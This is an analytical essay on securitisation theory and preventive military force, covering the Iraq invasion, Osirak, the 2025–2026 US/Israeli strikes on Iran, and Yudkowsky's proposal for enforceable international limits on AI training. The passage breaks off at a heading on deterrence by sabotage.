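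Trump's address met these conditions fairly well. He held the highest office in the country, told the story in the expected order, and made the danger vivid by describing a man in Georgia charged with beheading his neighbour. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) call "existential threat" a "code name of sorts" for a danger severe and acute enough to shake the foundations of the existing order, so the plot does not require that the country could literally cease to exist.

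Someone who warns of an extreme risk usually has less past experience to point to, because nobody has lived through a full nuclear war or a pandemic that ended civilisation. The speaker therefore has to rely more on the plot and on personal standing, and the audience has to take the word of an office-holder or an expert about what could happen.

Scholars disagree about how much declaring a threat achieves by itself. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka contrast two views in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. The internalist view, as in Wæver's account of the speech act, is that the declaration itself changes the situation. The externalist view is that the setting largely determines who can make such a declaration and whether anyone takes it seriously. Balzacq holds the externalist view, and built an edited volume on the assumptions that the audience is central and that speakers and contexts shape each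 other.

Research on avian flu gives some support to the externalists. Curley and Herington, whose work Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka describe, compared how Vietnam and Indonesia treated the disease. Vietnam's centralised state spread its message with little resistance. Indonesia's local administrations had more independence and repeatedly frustrated the efforts of politicians in Jakarta. A comparison of two countries cannot settle the matter, since they differ in many other ways, but the speech act alone does not explain the different results.

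### Whose agreement counts

The 1998 book treats the audience's acceptance as decisive but says little about who the audience is. Mark Salter, whose work Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. A model of how a virus spreads might persuade a committee of epidemiologists but not a public meeting.

Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister Tony Blair won over Parliament but not the public. The public's doubts did not prevent the war, because Parliament was what later writers call the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act.

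| Stage | Britain and Iraq, 2003 | US border, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of threat | Blair warns of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction | Trump warns of killings by illegal immigrants |
| Moral support | Public opinion withholds it | The public divides almost evenly |
| Formal mandate | Parliament agrees | Congress refuses most of the money |
| Measure | Invasion | Emergency declaration and troops at the border |

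In the American case, the enabling audience was the Congress that passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which lets a president declare an emergency and draw on powers scattered through other statutes. Those legislators voted more than forty years before Trump used the act, with no particular border crisis in mind. Such standing powers reverse the order that securitisation theorists describe, because the permission exists before anyone makes the claim of threat. Opponents then need enough votes to override a veto, whereas normally the government would need enough votes to act.

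Silence is harder to interpret than a vote, and Ide and colleagues mention the complaint that scholars mistake passive audiences for accepting ones. The Copenhagen School never assumed a free discussion among equals. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, quotes its view that acceptance "rests on coercion as well as on consent". This is realistic, but it makes the audience's role less reassuring for democracy. A population that keeps quiet because the police arrest critics would count as having accepted the threat, even though the measures taken against that threat would fail the test of openness to dissent.

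### Carl Schmitt and the exception

If a president can act after the legislature has refused, the power to decide may matter more than acceptance. The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Political Theology* (1922), writing that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception.

Schmitt argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation. Legislators cannot foresee every emergency or what each will require. When one comes, somebody has to judge that the situation is no longer normal and decide what to do, without a rule that settles the question. Whoever makes that judgement can suspend the constitution to save the state. Schmitt thought that liberals, who wanted government by laws instead of people, had overlooked the person who governs when no law applies. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's regime in his legal writing.

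Securitisation theory clearly resembles Schmitt's political realism, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka name among the bodies of thought that intersect with the theory. In both, someone declares a danger to survival and the normal rules are set aside. Wæver's 1995 version, in which elites decide what counts as a security problem, is especially close to Schmitt.

The 1998 version departs from Schmitt by making a claim's success depend on an audience. Schmitt defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, whereas the Copenhagen School allows for threats with no enemy behind them, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. Schmitt believed that the exception reveals who truly holds power, and he despised attempts to legislate it away. Wæver usually regards it as a failure of ordinary politics and wants issues to return to normal political debate.

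Critics doubt that the two elements fit together. Holger Stritzel, whom Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote, finds "two rather autonomous centres of gravity" in the theory, one in the power of the utterance and the other in a social process with actors, audiences and contexts. Scholars who stress the utterance come close to Schmitt's position, while those who stress the process have to explain what happens when the audience rejects the claim of threat.

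Schmitt's argument also proves less than he claimed. Somebody must decide whether an emergency exists, but it does not follow that one person must decide alone. A constitution can let a president declare the emergency, a parliament confirm it and a court review it. The Weimar constitution, under which Schmitt wrote, allowed the president to issue emergency decrees and parliament to demand their withdrawal. When parliament made that demand in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the decrees. A Schmittian can say that this revealed the true sovereign. But it also shows that parliament can hardly check a president who has the power to dissolve it, and a constitution can be written to avoid that defect.

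### The Paris School: security without an announcement

The French political sociologist Didier Bigo and others grouped as the Paris School argue that security grows mainly through the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka explain this approach with the idea of a "field", which Bigo takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is a social space whose members share interests and habits of thought but compete for standing.

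Professionals in this field profile populations, assess risks and exchange data. Because the same agencies and databases handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, officials come to treat them as points on one "security continuum". Asylum applicants then face procedures designed with smugglers and terrorists in mind, without anyone having had to persuade a public audience. The professionals also claim to know more about the danger than outsiders do, and the academics who work with them add scientific authority to that claim.

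Balzacq applied the approach to the European Union's systems for exchanging information. He found that linking the databases extended the reach of the security field and turned some officials into security professionals. Jef Huysmans adds that computer networks and scientific data often shape a political problem before politicians start to describe it. The American system for scoring possible terrorist targets fits this pattern. Officials built worst-case reasoning into its formula by ranking targets mainly by the consequences of an attack, and they could do this without a president declaring an emergency.

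A test designed for emergencies can easily miss routine measures of this kind. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones inside airports where states hold some arriving passengers, and found that governments often create such places through ordinary laws. The legislature may have fully authorised such a zone, and it need not be secret. The zone would probably fail a requirement that measures be temporary, since ordinary laws rarely expire, but few citizens would object to something they had never noticed.

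The Paris School defines securitisation so broadly that the concept can become hard to refute. Sarah Léonard analysed the main activities of Frontex, the European Union's border agency, as practices that securitise migration. Andrew Neal studied the agency's origins and concluded that it came from a risk-based approach rather than a successful securitising move. Christina Boswell found very few attempts in European public debate to connect migration with terrorism after September 2001. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka attribute such disagreements to the different weight scholars give to words and practices. If every passport check counts as securitisation, the label no longer separates exceptional power from administration, and it is little help in judging whether anyone has escaped democratic control.

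### Schmelzle: survival as the condition of every other value

Most of these arguments concern threats to a state or a society. In *Menschheit als Argument* ("humanity as an argument"), the political theorist Cord Schmelzle (2020) asks what would change if many people believed that humanity was in danger. Schmelzle limits the question to dangers that people perceive as foreseeable, preventable and existential. An asteroid that no technology could stop has little political effect, because nobody can usefully demand action against it. The perception need not be accurate, and Schmelzle argues that politics may suffer even if the catastrophe never comes.

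He expects that appeals to humanity's survival will narrow debate. People may still disagree about how to handle the danger technically, but anyone who questions whether it is a threat that requires action begins to look unreasonable. Copenhagen School authors call this depoliticisation. Schmelzle prefers "de-pluralisation", because securitisation often brings private conduct into public argument, as when politicians made the full-face veils worn by some Muslim women a matter for regulation.

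Narrower debate makes it easier to authorise new powers. According to Schmelzle, state actors who present something as a security problem are mainly trying to make such powers look legitimate. He sees the same pattern in international organisations, citing Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's finding that the World Health Organization widened its own mandate during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

Citizens can also use the argument against the government that makes it. If a state justifies its powers by the safety it provides, they may conclude that it loses its right to rule when it fails to keep them safe. Liberal societies rely on a division of moral labour, in which institutions look after the common good and individuals are otherwise free to pursue their own aims. People who think the institutions have failed may take on that task themselves. Schmelzle mentions environmental activists in Manchester who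 damaged about 80 sport utility vehicles. Democracies are vulnerable to this argument for two reasons. By its standard, they deserve support only if they protect people better than the alternatives, and their slow compromises make them look poorly suited to doing so.

Schmelzle thinks ordinary appeals to security have less force than this, because people weigh security against other things. In the 2000s, Germans who opposed the compulsory storage of communications data campaigned under the slogan "Freedom instead of fear". During the first coronavirus restrictions in 2020, moderate critics insisted that even the right to life must be balanced against other rights.

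The survival of humanity seems exempt from this weighing because the speakers Schmelzle discusses treat it as a *Metawert*, a value that makes the others possible. An extinct species has no freedom or justice to protect. Schmelzle adds the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that art, science and the care of traditions would lose much of their meaning for people alive now if they expected humanity to end soon. Almost any measure can look proportionate when it is meant to prevent such a loss.

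This explains the argument's appeal better than it justifies the measures. Staying alive is likewise necessary for everything else a person enjoys, yet people accept a small chance of dying when they drive to see friends. Even if something is necessary for all other values, not every small reduction in the risk to it is worth sacrificing any amount of them. A government would also have to show that no milder measure would work as well.

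Schmelzle offers scenarios and does not claim to measure how often these effects occur. His best evidence is the pandemic, when governments quickly restricted basic freedoms in response to a danger he considers far from existential. Citizens also argued back during the pandemic. He concludes that societies should prevent existential dangers early enough that nobody is tempted to resort to emergency rule, which would protect democracy as well as lives.

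### Experiments on threat framing

Schmelzle and the Copenhagen School both assume that describing something as a threat to survival changes what people will support. *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory* (Baele and Thomson, 2017) proposed testing this assumption with experiments, which could help explain when securitising moves succeed or fail. The results so far are mixed, and the effects mostly modest.

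Ide and colleagues gave 359 German students, aged 14 to 19, passages based on school textbooks. All the students read the same explanation of climate change. Some then read a text that recommended small changes in daily behaviour, such as switching off lights. Others read an alarmist text that called climate change a security risk, warned of mass migration and violent conflict, and presented the war in Darfur as a first example. The researchers randomly assigned the texts within each of 23 classes. Students who read the alarmist text were 16 per cent more likely to call action "very urgent", with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 26 per cent. The groups did not differ markedly in how important or immediate they considered the problem.

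Ide and colleagues found only weak evidence that the alarmist text directly made students more willing to change their own habits, support stricter German laws or favour interference in countries that fail to protect the climate. To look for an indirect effect, they estimated how far the choice of text had changed each student's sense of urgency, and checked whether that change predicted support for the measures. It predicted support for changed habits and stricter laws, though imprecisely, but did not predict support for interference abroad. The calculation assumes that the text affected support only through urgency, which is doubtful, since reading about war and migration could change someone's opinion of a law in other ways.

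These results fit politicisation better than securitisation. A stricter law on driving or heating is ordinary policy if a parliament debates and passes it. Interference in another country's affairs comes closest to an exceptional measure, and the alarmist text had no noticeable effect on support for it. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two texts came from the alarm, because the other text may have lowered students' sense of urgency by suggesting that switching off lights would help. Only five of the 44 schools the researchers approached took part.

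Combative language can even backfire. *War in the Abstract* (2026) reports an experiment on war metaphors in scientific communication, in which 801 respondents each completed 40 trials. The table shows how much their ratings changed on average when the description used war framing. The last column divides that change by its standard deviation, and values of about 0.2 are conventionally considered small.

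| Rating | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | −0.176 | −0.21 to −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Willingness to let government fund the work | −0.066 | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Support for the policy | −0.042 | −0.08 to −0.001 | −0.08 |
| Urgency | +0.035 | −0.005 to +0.075 | +0.07 |

War framing made the speaker somewhat less credible and may have slightly increased urgency, although the interval for urgency includes zero. Respondents whose trust fell most also tended to become less willing to fund the work. Readers may dislike warlike language from scientists and respond differently to a general or a president. But experts often make the first claims about extreme risks, and their influence depends on whether people believe them.

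In four experiments, McGillen found that the most effective securitising moves first aroused fear and then reduced it. Messages that aroused fear without reducing it made people defensive and less inclined to perceive a threat or support a security response. This fits research on health campaigns, where frightening messages tend to work only if people believe the recommended action will protect them.

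If that finding holds outside the laboratory, it gives politicians a reason to present remedies that look complete. A wall looks more complete than a programme honestly described as one that might lower a small risk by a third. Extreme risks make such remedies hard to present because no one can show that the danger has gone, and a speaker who stresses the remaining uncertainty may fail to persuade the audience.

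McGillen expected existential fear to matter too, but found no effect. He based this hypothesis on terror management theory, a psychological theory about how people defend their view of the world when something reminds them of their own death. The finding is therefore evidence against one explanation of how threat claims work. It has much less bearing on Schmelzle's argument, which concerns the end of humanity and the reasons people give for political action rather than personal fear of death.

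Other experiments also contradict simple expectations. Baele, Coan and Sterck (2017) found evidence against the common belief that numbers make security claims more convincing. In initial findings from a study of American refugee policy, Isabel Williams reported that only humanitarian arguments for restrictions noticeably changed opinions.

Experiments of this kind may understate the effect of a sustained campaign, because reading a single text in a classroom or an online survey is a poor substitute for months of speeches and news coverage. They also measure individual attitudes, and the cases of Blair and Trump show that a government can sometimes proceed without persuading most people.

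### Problems with the theory

Securitisation theorists have no agreed way to tell when an audience has accepted a threat. The 1998 book requires only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. Nicole Jackson suggested looking for a change in policy, which can at least be observed. But a researcher who infers acceptance from a new policy cannot then use acceptance to explain that policy. By this test, Trump's emergency declaration would also count as proof that Americans had agreed with him. Polls, votes and court challenges are better evidence because they can show that an audience rejected the claim.

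The choice of cases makes this worse. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note that the literature concentrates on securitising moves that succeeded. Suppose leaders make a hundred such moves and ten succeed. A scholar who studies only those ten will find a speech warning of a threat before every emergency measure, and may conclude that such speeches are very powerful, even though nine in ten failed. To learn why some moves succeed, researchers need to compare them with moves that failed.

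Scholars also apply the theory in different ways. Stritzel (2007) complains of contradictory applications and quotes Wæver's admission that the empirical studies "do not follow a standardised format". A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the theory has never caught on in North America partly because it describes a process but falls well short of a full causal explanation. That criticism is fair, because the theory cannot predict how often a claim of threat will lead to emergency rule. But the description can still help a citizen or legislator who wants to know what a government is asking for and on whose authority.

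Focusing on speech also leaves out people who cannot safely speak. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recount Lene Hansen's example of honour killings in Pakistan, where a woman who says publicly that she is in danger may increase the danger. In Ken Booth's words, "insecurity is frequently a zipped lip". Scholars who start from successful claims will tend to record the fears of people who already have a platform.

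Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit made a much more serious charge in *Is securitization theory racist?* (2020), arguing that the Copenhagen School contrasts the reasoned "normal politics" of Europe with a primal disorder that it associates especially with Africa, and that this picture leaves out both colonial violence and the racial violence of ordinary liberal politics. Wæver and Buzan rejected the charge in *Racism and responsibility* the same year. They said the article distorted their texts through selective and misleading quotation, and called its method "deepfake". Baele and Jalea (2021) describe the exchange as a heated controversy over the theory's critical credentials.

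Whether the founding texts are racist depends largely on close reading of disputed passages. The point about normal politics can be judged separately, and it matters for any attempt to measure what people lose under emergency rule. In the American South before the civil rights laws of the 1960s, Black citizens faced violence and exclusion from the vote under what officials regarded as normal politics. A scholar who used those ordinary rules as a democratic baseline would have recorded no loss of democratic control as long as the authorities kept applying them.

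## Military action against threats that may never materialise

A state that goes to war over a future danger may kill thousands of people to prevent something that would never have happened. Under international law, whether a state may strike first therefore depends on how close an attack is. A state uses pre-emptive force against an attack it believes is imminent, and preventive force against a threat that might develop later, such as a reactor that could one day produce material for a bomb.

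### The Caroline test and Article 51

Lawyers usually begin with an 1837 raid in which British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into the United States, seized the steamboat Caroline, which had been supplying Canadian rebels, and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard, as Lawfare recounts, and the two governments agreed to disagree about the facts. Under this test, a state may strike first only if an attack is very close and nothing short of force can stop it.

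The UN Charter of 1945 appears stricter. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorise force. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, reads these rules literally. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, she says pre-emptive strikes always break international law unless the Council has approved them. The United States and some other governments think the older right to answer an imminent attack survived the Charter.

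| Use of force | The other state | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | has attacked | Article 51 permits it, if the force is necessary and proportionate |
| Pre-emptive | is about to attack | The United States and some other states accept it; some lawyers do not |
| Preventive | might become able or willing to attack later | Most governments and lawyers reject it |

President George W. Bush blurred the distinction between the second and third rows in 2002. In a speech at West Point that June, he claimed a right to disarm enemies whose weapons might threaten America in the future, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007). His National Security Strategy followed in September. Jurists had often looked for a visible mobilisation of armies as the sign of an imminent attack, but the strategy's chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us* argued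 that terrorists and rogue states would give no such warning, and so "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat". O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) pointed out that the strategy kept the word "preemption" but extended it to preventive war, for which a government needs no evidence of an imminent attack.

The strategy was right that an attack may come with little visible warning, since a terrorist can carry a weapon across a border without moving a single tank. But the visibility of an attack does not determine how soon it will come. Poor visibility is a reason to accept less obvious evidence that an attack is coming, but evidence is still needed. Advocates of striking Iraq first also cited Webster that September, as History News Network records, although his letter had set a demanding limit on the right they were invoking.

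### Iraq: what the public heard and what the agencies wrote

On the day the strategy appeared, PBS (2002) reported that it would support the White House's campaign for possible action against Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. Dick Cheney had already told an audience of veterans on 26 August that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. On 24 September the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy some of them within 45 minutes of an order. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. On 7 October Bush said that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as "a mushroom cloud".

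At the start of October, after about three weeks' work, the American intelligence agencies sent Congress their joint judgement in a classified National Intelligence Estimate. Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

The dissents concerned the claims that made the danger look greatest. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The main physical evidence for one was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were meant for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes probably had another purpose. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to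 spread chemical or biological agents.

In testimony that the CIA declassified on 7 October, an intelligence official called the chance that Saddam would start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future "low". The official rated the chance that Saddam would use them if he thought an American attack was coming as "pretty high". On that view, the invasion might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

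Most citizens saw only an unclassified summary, published on 4 October, which omitted many of the estimate's qualifications and the names of the agencies that disagreed. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these omissions and found that most of the full estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

### The votes and the inquiries

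The House of Representatives authorised war against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October 2002, and the Senate by 77 to 23 early the next day. Members could read the full intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in a secure room. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had read the full estimate and voted against the war.

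UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found some banned missiles but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. These results should have lowered the estimated chance that Iraq had such weapons, but American and British leaders treated them as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well.

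In Britain, the House of Commons approved the war on 18 March by 412 votes to 149, after rejecting by 396 to 217 an amendment saying that the case for war had not been made. The day before, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had told Parliament in a short written answer that the war would be lawful. His longer, confidential advice to Blair on 7 March, which Parliament did not see before it voted, had been much more hesitant. He wrote that a further Security Council resolution would be the safest course, and he rejected the American doctrine of force against future dangers. The British and American governments instead based their main legal case on earlier Security Council resolutions about Iraq.

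After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, questioned captured officials and read their files. In its final report in 2004, it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team found no stockpiles, but it thought that Saddam wanted to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so the intention that Bush and Blair feared was at least partly real.

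Sir John Chilcot's official British inquiry reported in 2016 that Saddam Hussein posed no imminent threat in March 2003, that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options, and that ministers presented their judgements with unjustified certainty. It also found that neither policy-makers nor the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction.

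| Test | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The decision was public, but most of the evidence was secret | The decision was public, but the evidence and the full legal advice were secret |
| Open to dissent | Yes; 156 members voted no and opponents marched freely | Yes; ministers resigned and hundreds of thousands marched in London |
| Authorised by a legislature | Yes, but Congress left the final decision to the president five months before the invasion | Yes, two days before the invasion, with troops already in place |
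| Reviewable by a court | No; an appeals court dismissed a challenge as premature | No; the High Court declined to interpret the Security Council resolution |
| Limited in time | No; the authorisation lasted until Congress repealed it in December 2025 | No |

The claimed threat from Iraq did not stop Congress or Parliament from debating the war, and large minorities in both voted against it. But secrecy limited what members could know and contest. A member of Congress who doubted the claim about aluminium tubes could not cite the Energy Department's dissent on television, and a British MP could not quote legal doubts that the government had kept secret. The 2002 US authorisation also had no end date. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited it to justify killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad, although Saddam had been dead for thirteen years.

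Fuller information might not have changed the result. Members of Congress faced elections a year after the attacks of September 2001, most Labour MPs were reluctant to defeat their own prime minister, and many opponents of the war also believed that Iraq had some weapons. Still, the strongest doubts within the two governments were about how near and how likely the danger was, and legislators heard the least about those doubts before voting on the war.

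### Osirak and whether preventive strikes work

Even a well-informed legislature would need to know whether a preventive strike reduces the danger. The most closely studied strike also took place in Iraq. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was close to completion. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said the strike had prevented another Holocaust. He also argued that time was short, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

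The United States joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the raid. It said at the time that a state's capacity to destroy another could not by itself justify defensive force (quoted in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*). By that standard, defensive force also requires evidence of an attack.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reconstruct how Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor affected Iraq's nuclear programme. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but had no firm programme to build one. Osirak was also poorly suited to producing weapons material, and foreign inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam started a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium.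 That route was slower and harder, and the programme was badly run, yet by the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that an attack can increase the long-term risk of proliferation even if it destroys its target.

Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq onto the harder route, and that the lost years mattered because war and inspections then ended the programme. Cheney, who was defence secretary in 1991, thanked Israel for having made that war easier. But this success depended on Saddam invading Kuwait, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. A strike delays a programme, and the value of the delay depends on what both governments do with it. Syria is a better example for supporters of preventive strikes. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007 and Syria did not visibly rebuild it, although the civil war that broke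 out four years later may explain why. With so few cases, and no way to see what would have happened without the strikes, nobody can give a reliable success rate.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran is now the main example in this argument. Israel attacked its nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on 13 June 2025, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he was acting against a threat to Israel's survival. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd June 2025* (2025), the British foreign secretary told MPs the next day that the American defence secretary had called the action "intentionally limited". Three months earlier Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Security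 Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, but Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls both countries' attacks manifest violations of the UN Charter. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days, and the Senate then rejected a resolution to restrain the president.

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, with much wider declared aims. According to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), they wanted to bring about regime change as well as hit Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Israel's defence minister called the operation a "preemptive attack", and Netanyahu said it would "remove the existential threat", as quoted in Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran*.

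The intelligence made public did not show that Iran was preparing to attack. American officials privately told congressional staff that they had no sign Iran had planned to strike US forces first, according to two people cited in the Bangor Daily News (2026). The next day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the imminent threat was that Israel was expected to attack and Iran would then retaliate against Americans (quoted in Caldwell, 2026, *US Struck Iran Based on Intel on Israel Attack Plans, Officials Say*). On this account, the danger to the United States followed from an ally's decision. Washington could first have tried to stop the Israeli attack, so it is difficult to say that there was "no choice of means".

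On 18 March Gabbard told the Senate in writing that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no efforts to rebuild it, as Hall and Schneid (2026) reported. She was less clear when she spoke, saying that Iran had been "trying to recover" and still intended to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor (2026). When members of the House asked her the next day whether the threat had been imminent, she stood by her statement that only the president could determine that, ABC News reported. Leaving that judgement to the president alone is a clear case of sovereign security, and it makes the intelligence agencies' own estimate irrelevant.

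The government later dropped imminence from its legal case. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in an opinion published on 21 April that Iran had attacked Americans and Israelis for decades, directly and through armed groups, and that the resulting armed conflict had never ended. He concluded that the United States therefore did not have to show again that an attack was imminent, or even that force was necessary. The opinion is reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) makes a similar case, citing the view of Brian Egan, a legal adviser under President Obama, that a state need not reassess imminence before each action in a continuing fight.

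According to Just Security's critique of the opinion, Egan's rule covers only a state that "has lawfully resorted to force", and he was speaking of armed groups and of imminence, not of necessity. Russia was already fighting Ukraine when it invaded in 2022, and that did not make the invasion lawful. The claim of an unbroken war also contradicts President Trump's announcement in June 2025 of an "Official END" to the fighting. These objections seem convincing, because if an old conflict could remove the need for a new justification, any state with a long record of clashes with a neighbour could attack whenever it chose.

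Rubinstein's better argument, made in a footnote, is that a state cannot reasonably have to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then self-defence would be futile. The best time to act against a nuclear threat may well come before it is imminent in Webster's sense. But this is the reasoning used in 2002, and it has no obvious limit, since it would also justify bombing a research reactor, a centrifuge factory or a university department. Some governments may prefer to break the rule openly, or to claim what Just Security describes as a "right to self-preservation" against existential threats. But under such a right, each state would judge for itself when its survival was at stake.

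The old limit on military action still affected at least one ally, Britain, which took no part in the strikes. After Iran retaliated against Arab states in the region, the UK government (2026) allowed American forces to use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against the missile sites used in those attacks, and published a summary of its legal advice.

Congress had not authorised the war. The War Powers Act of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not approved, with a possible 30-day extension (NHPR, *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran*, 2026). More than 90 days had passed when the House voted 215 to 208 on 3 June to end the fighting. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that the vote would weaken the president in peace negotiations and that the operation had already ended (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim,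 *House votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke*, 2026). The administration also claimed that its continuing limited strikes did not count as warfare (Jewish Insider, *House passes war powers resolution to block military action against Iran*, 2026).

On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to join the House in directing the president to withdraw forces from the Iran war. It was the first time both chambers had done so under the 1973 act, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). The resolution did not go to the president for signature and was not binding, as NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) notes. A House Democratic aide, however, told CNN that it would be binding. To stop the war with an ordinary law, Congress would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In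 July the House passed a second resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one, according to the Associated Press's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026).

The 2026 war does worse on the five tests than the invasion of Iraq. It was public and people could oppose it, but the legislature never authorised it, the 60-day limit did not end it, and American courts have usually refused to hear challenges to undeclared wars. Bush had to persuade Congress in 2002 before he acted, whereas in 2026 Congress had to find a majority to stop a war already in progress, and the war continued even after Congress found one.

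The strikes have not settled the nuclear question either. An initial agreement in June 2026 required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), but the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* records that armed conflict later resumed. The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported that when mediators held new talks that autumn, Iran said nobody had raised the transfer of its highly enriched uranium abroad. At the start of December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, that the naval blockade of Iran would last "as long as we need", and that he would be "okay" if Congress refused more money for the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. CBS News reported that week that oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. The strikes may have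 ruined Iran's enrichment plants, but they have also given Iran a reason to want a weapon, as the attack on Osirak did for Iraq.

### Yudkowsky's call for enforceable limits on AI

A few writers have extended the case for preventive force to artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Time magazine in March 2023 that building an AI much more intelligent than people with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone. Since one project anywhere could cause this, he wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce advanced AI models. Governments would track the specialised chips used for training and cap the computing power anyone could use for it, then lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a prohibited data centre, he wrote, the others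 should be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

This differs from the one percent doctrine, because Yudkowsky considers the catastrophe very likely. His conclusion depends on that estimate, and most of the disagreement with it comes from people who estimate the risk differently. If a strike would reduce the risk of human extinction by a tenth but carry a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the expected loss from war is 50 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90 per cent expects the strike to save 720 million lives, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent expects it to save 8 million. The expected gain and loss are equal when the risk is about 6 per cent. Researchers' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, and no past cases can settle who is right.

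Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied that he opposed violence by individuals, which he considered wrong and useless, and that he wanted states to enforce a treaty with rules so clear that nobody would need to be bombed. That answers the charge of vigilantism, but not the question of whether a strike would be legal. A treaty does not bind a state that refuses to sign it, and operating a data centre is not an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Security Council could authorise a strike, but the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can each veto it. An agreement that both had signed would be much more realistic, and would probably have to rely more on inspections than on bombing.

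### Deterrence by sabotage

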